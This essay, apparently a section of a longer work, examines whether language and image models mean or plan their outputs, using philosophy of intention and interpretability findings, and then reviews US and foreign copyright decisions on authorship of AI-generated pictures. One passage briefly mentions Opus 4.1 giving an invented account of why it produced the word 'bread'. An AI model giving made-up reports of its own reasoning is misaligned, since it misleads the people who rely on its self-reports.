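R. G. Collingwood argued in *The Principles of Art* (1938) that craftsmen must know precisely what they want to make before they make it, a rule he applied only to craft. Someone who sets out to build a table with only a vague idea of its size is no craftsman. A craftsman plans by starting from the end and working out the means, then carries out the means to reach the end. Claude's couplet has this structure, since the network represented "rabbit" before it wrote "like". The open models that settled on a rhyme sound but not a word are closer to the person with only a vague idea of the table.

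For Collingwood, art works differently. A poet who makes up verses on a walk has no specifications for the poem, and people do not know exactly what they feel until they have expressed it. Collingwood argues that writing the poem still has a direction, unlike spilling ink, because the poet acts deliberately throughout, altering an unsatisfactory line until it is right. Most language models cannot alter a line once they have written it. DiffusionGemma can, but on Collingwood's account the changes would also have to work out an emotion.

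People often start speaking before they know how they will finish. In an essay of about 1805 on how thoughts take shape during speech, Heinrich von Kleist imagines Mirabeau in June 1789, answering the official who had come to repeat the king's order that the assembly disperse. Mirabeau begins by politely confirming that they have heard the order. Kleist is certain that Mirabeau did not yet know he would end by declaring that only the force of bayonets would move them. Willem Levelt's *Speaking* (1989), a standard account of how people produce sentences, likewise describes speakers as starting to pronounce a sentence while they are still working out the rest.

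There is good reason not to require full foresight before saying that a person or a model meant something. Under that requirement, Mirabeau did not mean "bayonets", and people mean little of what they say in conversation. If a model starts a line without a rhyme and settles on one three words before the end, that does not by itself show that it didn't mean the rhyme. But Mirabeau wanted to defy the king, and this guided each clause as it came. The better question for a model is whether anything comparable guides its choices along the way.

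### Partial plans

Michael Bratman allows for partial foresight in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People have limited time to think, so they settle some matters early and fill in the details later. Once they have formed an intention, they resist reconsidering it, work out how to carry it out, and rule out options that conflict with it. Claude's planned "rabbit" resembles an intention in that it led to "like" as a means of getting there. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found a hint of resistance to reconsideration. After "Haggis is", Llama was less certain about its later words when the user had asked for any food than when the user had asked about haggis, as though the forced topic conflicted with one it already favoured.

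One of Bratman's examples fits the line break in Claude's couplet even better. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, knowing that the games are linked so that only one target can be hit. The player aims at both targets and hits one. Bratman argues that the player hit it intentionally but had not intended to hit that target in particular, because the player would then have had to intend to hit the other one too, knowing that hitting both was impossible. Claude had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, so it may, like the player, have been aiming at two endings without having settled on either.

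People do many things on purpose without planning them, such as catching a ball that someone suddenly throws. Bratman discusses this case and can allow that the catch is intentional, because he distinguishes acting intentionally from having an intention. His theory therefore explains what a plan adds, but an action without a plan may still have a purpose.

### Reasons and descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "Why are you doing that?" and expect a reason. "No particular reason" still counts as an answer, so doodling and improvising can be intentional. The question doesn't apply if the person truthfully answers "I didn't know I was doing that." The same action can be intentional under one description and not under another. A man who knows he is sawing a plank, but not that it is Smith's, is intentionally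 sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank.

Anscombe also imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective records what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the record is wrong. Lindsey's first result looks like the shopper's case, since the model compared "bread" with its earlier state and called the word a mistake. Injecting the concept was like rewriting the list to match the basket. But Anscombe also thought that people's knowledge of what they are doing helps to bring it about, and neither the model's earlier state nor the injected concept had produced the word "bread".

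Donald Davidson raised a strong objection to Anscombe in "Intending" (1978). A man pressing hard to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is coming out. If it does, he has made ten copies intentionally without knowing it. A defender of Anscombe can reply that the man still knows he is writing and trying to make copies, and that he acts under this description. If Davidson is right, the open models' poor record on Lindsey's question is evidence only against their self-knowledge, and they could still have written with a purpose.

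### Prediction and selection

In "True Believers" (1981), Daniel Dennett argues that a system has beliefs and desires, whatever goes on inside it, if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Nobody could predict a chess program's next move by tracing its circuits, but we can often guess it by assuming that the program wants to win. Dennett considers the objection that this test is too easy to pass, since we could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and it would behave as expected. He replies that this description doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't have predicted without it.

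On this view, all competent rhyming models want to rhyme, including Gemma-2-2B, which chose "habit" only at the last step. Where a model keeps its rhyme matters only if it changes the predictions, which it sometimes does. Someone who knows that Claude plans to end on "rabbit" can predict the comparison that leads up to it, which nobody could do for a model that chose its rhyme at the last word.

Other philosophers explain a thing's function by its history. Larry Wright, in "Functions" (1973), proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because hearts exist because they pump blood. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), extended this idea to things that have never occurred before. If a chameleon takes on a pattern that no chameleon has shown before,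 the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because that is what the mechanism producing it is for.

Training is the counterpart of natural selection here. It adjusts one network instead of choosing among many, but it keeps adjustments because they reduce errors. On this view, Wu and colleagues' distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs is about function. Breadcrumbs help with later words only as a side effect, like the sound a heart makes, whereas pre-caching exists because it helps with them. The "rabbit" features at the line break hardly help with the next word, "His", so they probably exist because they help with the end of the line. By Millikan's argument, the function of this particular "rabbit" would then be to prepare for a rhyme, even if the couplet was new.

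Davidson's "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987) supplied the standard objection to historical accounts. In his example, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact replica of Davidson. On a historical account, the replica's heart would pump blood but have no function, because it has no history of selection, which seems absurd. Millikan accepts this conclusion and holds that the replica would have no beliefs or intentions either. On such accounts, two identical networks, one trained and one assembled by chance, would also differ in purpose, even though any intervention would affect both in the same way. The history therefore matters for explaining why a network plans, but an engineer who only wants to steer its output can ignore it.

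### A planned rhyme and a layout fixed by noise

The accounts disagree about whether the model meant the rhyme, but they largely agree about an object's position in a diffusion image when the initial noise determined it.

| Account | "Like" leading to "rabbit" | Position that comes from the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Collingwood, craft | Has the structure, without evidence of a maker who knows the end | No |
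| Collingwood, art | No | No |
| Bratman | In part, as a small and perhaps unsettled plan | No evidence so far |
| Anscombe | Only if the model can give its reason | No |
| Dennett | Yes, where it improves prediction | No |
| Wright and Millikan | Probably | No, unless someone chose the noise for its layout |

Anscombe's point about descriptions explains why the answer is "no" for position but not for everything else in the picture. Suppose a prompt asks for a dog and the dog appears in the lower left. We can predict the subject well by assuming the model is trying to draw a dog, and training rewarded it for matching captions. Nothing similar explains the dog's position, since with a different seed the model would have drawn it elsewhere just as readily.

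Bratman's entry is less certain because the network soon forms its own rough layout, which Tinaz and colleagues were able to change early in generation. If the network also arranged the rest of the scene to suit the dog, the layout would begin to work like a partial plan.

On Wright's account, the answer changes when someone chooses the noise. When Ban and colleagues searched for noise that put an object in the requested place, the noise they kept was there because of the layout it produced. Newman and colleagues' program similarly finished only the maze videos that were heading for the gift. In both cases the purpose comes from the selection, and the generator need not foresee anything. Courts and copyright offices have had to decide how much of such a purpose belongs to a user who types a prompt.

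### The sceptics' case

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

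As a prediction about chatbots, this has fared badly, since current ones give sensible advice on problems of that kind. Defenders of the argument can reply that good advice shows only that the chatbots have learned more patterns. Bender and Koller also limit their argument to training on text alone, and they accept that a system could learn some meaning from data that connect words to something else. Developers now train chatbots on pictures and on feedback about whether their answers help people. The argument also relies heavily on the word "intends". "Rabbit" influenced the choice of "like" whether or not Claude had anything to communicate about rabbits, so the couplet can show purpose in Wright's sense without showing that Claude meant anything by it in Bender and Koller's sense.

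"Role play with large language models" (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, treats a chatbot as a system that plays characters, so when it says "I meant to", it produces what such a character would say. The paper's example is twenty questions. A model that claims to have thought of an object may not have settled on one, and if the player regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies.

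The reasoning holds for that game, since a model that had already settled on one object would name it in every regeneration. But a model can plan without having settled on one option, as the accountant and bookkeeper example showed. Asvin G. and Lindsey also argue that chat training moves a model away from pure role play. Their evidence is that chat-trained models favour particular topics before they begin writing and predict the next words with more certainty when continuing their own text than another model's. The models they tested are well behind the newest ones, and a strong habit of choosing one food would produce some of the same results.

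Shanahan and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to what a model says about itself, including Opus 4.1's invented story about bread. It applies less to the couplet, because researchers tested that by changing activations and reading the next line, without relying on the model's account of itself.

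## Whether the user foresaw the picture: copyright decisions

Copyright offices and courts have to decide whether the person who typed the prompt is the author of the picture. In the United States, the question goes back to *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884). A printing company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde argued that a photograph has no author because a machine makes it. The Supreme Court disagreed. It defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin" and held that copyright could cover photographs that represent an author's original conceptions.

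The Court relied on what Sarony had done to give his "mental conception" visible form, not on the conception alone. He had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and evoked the expression he wanted. Later courts have applied this reasoning element by element. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), a court held that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church did not cover their clothing, the pose, or the church under a blue sky.

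### *Zarya of the Dawn*

Kristina Kashtanova wrote the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and made its pictures with Midjourney, an image generator that returns four pictures for each prompt. The U.S. Copyright Office reviewed the book's registration in a February 2023 letter, reprinted at length in *Copyright Office*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The Office accepted Kashtanova's authorship of the text and of the selection and arrangement of words and pictures, but not of the pictures. Kashtanova had described entering "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts" to get close to an intended image.

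Much of the Office's argument was that users cannot predict Midjourney's specific output, whereas artists who use editing tools choose what to change and control each step. Because Midjourney starts from random noise, a prompt does not guarantee a particular picture and works more like a suggestion than an order. The Office compared Kashtanova to a client who gives an artist general directions, and to someone who types the same words into an image search engine. In its view, neither is the author of the resulting picture, even if it closely matches what they had in mind.

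The search engine is a good comparison because a picture can match someone's idea without that idea having shaped it. The argument from prediction is weaker, since photographs of lightning have authors even though no photographer knows what shape the lightning will take. Kashtanova's lawyer objected in IPWatchdog's *Recognizing AI-Assisted Art* (2023) that the legal standard is a "modicum of creativity", whether or not the artist could predict the result.

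### From prediction to control

Two years later, the U.S. Copyright Office no longer treated prediction as decisive. It wrote in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) that the issue is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome", and concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control with the technology then generally available.

To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture showed the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the "highly detailed wood" that the prompt also requested. Gemini determined the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and gave it a human hand to hold the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different picture the second time.

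The Office also relied on cases about people who commission work from others. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man who told a printer in detail how to combine a set of maps was the author of the result, because the printer only had to transcribe his instructions. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman who told programmers what their software should do was not an author. The Office considers prompts closer to the second case, especially when a system rewrites them before generating an image.

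The law firm Perkins Coie objects that the Copyright Office does not clearly explain why users who can show enough influence over the result cannot count as directing the process. But experiments support the Office on layout. Ban and colleagues found that the starting noise can keep an object from appearing where the prompt asks for it. They tested older models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

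Some commenters compared prompting to Jackson Pollock's dripping and flinging of paint, in which he could not control exactly where the paint would land. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers, the texture and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own movements. Someone who leaves a camera running to photograph wildlife likewise chooses the angle, location and exposure. A commentator in the National Law Review finds the Office's conclusion hard to accept, since many artists work by making small random marks and adopting them.

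Both sides accept that an artist can use chance, but they disagree about how much the artist must decide. Pollock left details of the paint to chance within a composition he was building, while someone writing a prompt often leaves the composition itself to chance. This difference of degree would shrink if generators followed instructions more closely.

### The user's own drawings and edits

The Office treats a drawing given to an AI system differently from a written description. Kashtanova also submitted *Rose Enigma*, made by giving a system a hand-drawn mask with roses and a short prompt asking for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The output kept the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the arrangement of stems and leaves. In 2023, the Office registered the parts of the drawing that remained visible in the output, but not the realistic lips or the lighting, which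 the system had added.

By contrast, the Office's Review Board refused to register *Suryast*, for which the applicant had an AI system redraw a photograph in the style of Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office explains that the result did not clearly show the applicant's own work. A person who supplies a picture therefore gets protection only for the parts of it that can still be seen in the output.

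Editing a generated picture can also count as authorship. Midjourney lets users select part of a picture and regenerate only that part with a new prompt, for instance to turn a meadow trail into a stream. The Office says that tools like this, unlike prompts alone, can let users control the selection and placement of individual elements. Whether the edits are creative enough for copyright depends on the case.

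### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

The main court test of this reasoning concerns *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a Midjourney picture that won Jason Allen an art competition at a state fair in 2022. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's brief, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Allen entered prompts at least 624 times. He picked a picture, had Midjourney make four variations of it, and selected one. He then retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it.

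Allen described his prompts in general terms, such as the subject, tone, colours, composition and era, but would not disclose their wording, which he said could be like explaining a magic trick. The Office offered to consider registering his own changes if he gave up his claim to the generated material. He declined, and the Review Board refused registration in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D’opéra Spatial* (2023). In 2024 he sued in a federal court in Colorado.

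IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) summarises Allen's two main arguments about foresight. He compares himself to Sarony because he used more than 600 prompts to realise a specific mental conception. He also argues that "unintentional and unforeseen results are a cornerstone" of creative work. The arguments are compatible if he foresaw the general scene and accepted the rest when he saw it, but then his claim to the details depends on his having accepted them.

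Allen relies for this on *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings copied from old paintings. The court remarked that a copyist whose hand slips because of bad eyesight or a clap of thunder may adopt the accidental variation and copyright it. The government replies that the slip is still the copyist's own mark, whereas Midjourney made the picture that Allen accepted. Allen concedes that selecting a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

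The government uses randomness as evidence of how much of the picture came from somewhere other than the user, but does not argue that it rules out copyright. In one example from Midjourney's documentation, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers with different shapes, shades of green and eyes. Midjourney also warned that someone who asked for a party with "no cake" would probably get a cake.

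These examples come from short prompts, so they don't show what Midjourney did with Allen's. Because he withheld the wording, nobody can compare his final prompt with the picture to see how much he had specified. His claim to a specific mental conception therefore rests largely on his own account.

The case was still pending on 25 November 2026, when *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) reported that both sides had asked for a ruling without a trial. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* lists the judge as William J. Martinez. His decision may be narrow, because he is reviewing whether the Office's refusal was arbitrary or unlawful based on the record it had. The government argues that even if Allen wins, the court could only send the application back for reconsideration. It also says the case does not concern models released since early 2025 that let users edit a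 picture step by step in plain English.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that an author must be human. That ruling does not settle Allen's claim, because Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the author, while Allen says that he is the author himself.

### How other countries decide

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), an infringement suit over a picture made with Stable Diffusion, the Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result from the U.S. Copyright Office. Both required an author to be human, but the court held that the user was the author because the user's selection of more than 150 prompts, with later adjustments, reflected personal expression and "intellectual achievements".

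The Chinese court counted repeated prompting as evidence of creative choice, while the U.S. Copyright Office compares it to "re-rolling" the dice. The Chinese ruling does not bind other courts in China. The Office's 2025 report also describes how several other jurisdictions approach the question.

| Place | What can make a user the author |
|---|---|
| Japan, 2024 guidelines | The amount and content of the prompts, the number of attempts, selection among outputs, and later human changes |
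| South Korea, 2023 guide | Creative changes to the output, or creative selection and rearrangement, with protection only for that contribution |
| European Union, most member states' view in 2024 | Significant human input in the creative process |
| United Kingdom, 1988 law | For a computer-generated work with no human author, making the arrangements necessary for its creation |

The British rule does not require the user to have foreseen the picture, or even to have made a creative choice. But Parliament passed it long before generative AI, and when the government reviewed it in 2022, no court had applied it to AI. A Czech court ruled that an AI tool cannot be an author, but that ruling does not settle how much a user must do to count as one.

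### Choosing one picture from thousands

Some commenters told the U.S. Copyright Office that a user who keeps prompting until the picture is right is like a painter who keeps adding paint. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel until it lands on something the user likes. The law professor Daniel Gervais imagined a customer who wants a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery. The customer had the idea first and the painting matches it, but the customer did not paint it.

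At four pictures per prompt, Allen's 624 prompts would have produced 2,496 pictures, not counting variations. Choosing one of them conveys about as much information as answering eleven yes-or-no questions, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. Eleven answers could determine a few large features, such as whether the main figure stands on the left or the right, but would leave nearly everything else to the generator. Doubling the number of pictures would add only one more answer.

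Selection has much more effect if each choice becomes the starting point for the next. Choosing one picture out of four gives as much information as answering two yes-or-no questions, so ten rounds give as much as twenty answers and use only 40 pictures. To give as much information with a single choice, the user would need more than a million pictures (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A user who repeatedly varies the best picture so far is therefore closer to the painter than to the gambler, provided the variations keep what the user chose.

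The government says nothing in the record suggests that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last one. But he could learn from the rejected pictures and revise his words, so the earlier prompts may have influenced how he worded the last one. How much control this gave him depends on how reliably changing the wording changed the picture in the way he intended. That can't be determined from the record without the prompts.

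Unpredictability alone therefore doesn't defeat a claim to authorship. A series of choices that build on one another is a better basis for a claim than choosing from many finished pictures, which does little to establish authorship. Neither the 2023 letter nor the 2025 report gives a convincing reason to treat such a series as mere luck.

### Seeds, layouts and editable plans

The U.S. Copyright Office notes that Midjourney users who reuse a seed and prompt get nearly identical pictures. On the second run, the user knows almost exactly what will appear but has contributed nothing new. Even foreseeing the picture completely is therefore not enough for authorship, just as it isn't for someone using a photocopier.

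If the user keeps the seed fixed while changing the prompt, the composition often stays the same and the user can see what each change does. This weakens the Copyright Office's argument that revising a prompt is like rolling the dice again. But the user still did not devise the composition, which came largely from the noise.

A user who supplied a layout, such as the noisy grid of objects that Yue and Vance used, would have a stronger claim. An artist who arranged the objects personally could claim whatever part of the arrangement remained visible, much as Kashtanova could with the drawing of the mask. The arrangement would also have to be minimally creative, which a plain row of apples might not be.

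A written plan is harder to classify. If the user writes it, the Office would probably treat it as a long prompt, and the Office holds that even highly detailed prompts do not control how a system carries them out. If the model writes the plan and the user edits it, the edit matters only if the picture follows it. In Xu and colleagues' tests, pictures reliably followed only edits to colour, so an edited plan might show that the user controlled the colours but not the number or position of the objects.

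The Office says it might reach a different conclusion if prompts came to give users enough control. *Andrien* suggests that a user would have a good claim to be the author if a generator followed their detailed layout as faithfully as the printer followed the instructions for the maps, even if the generator did all the drawing.
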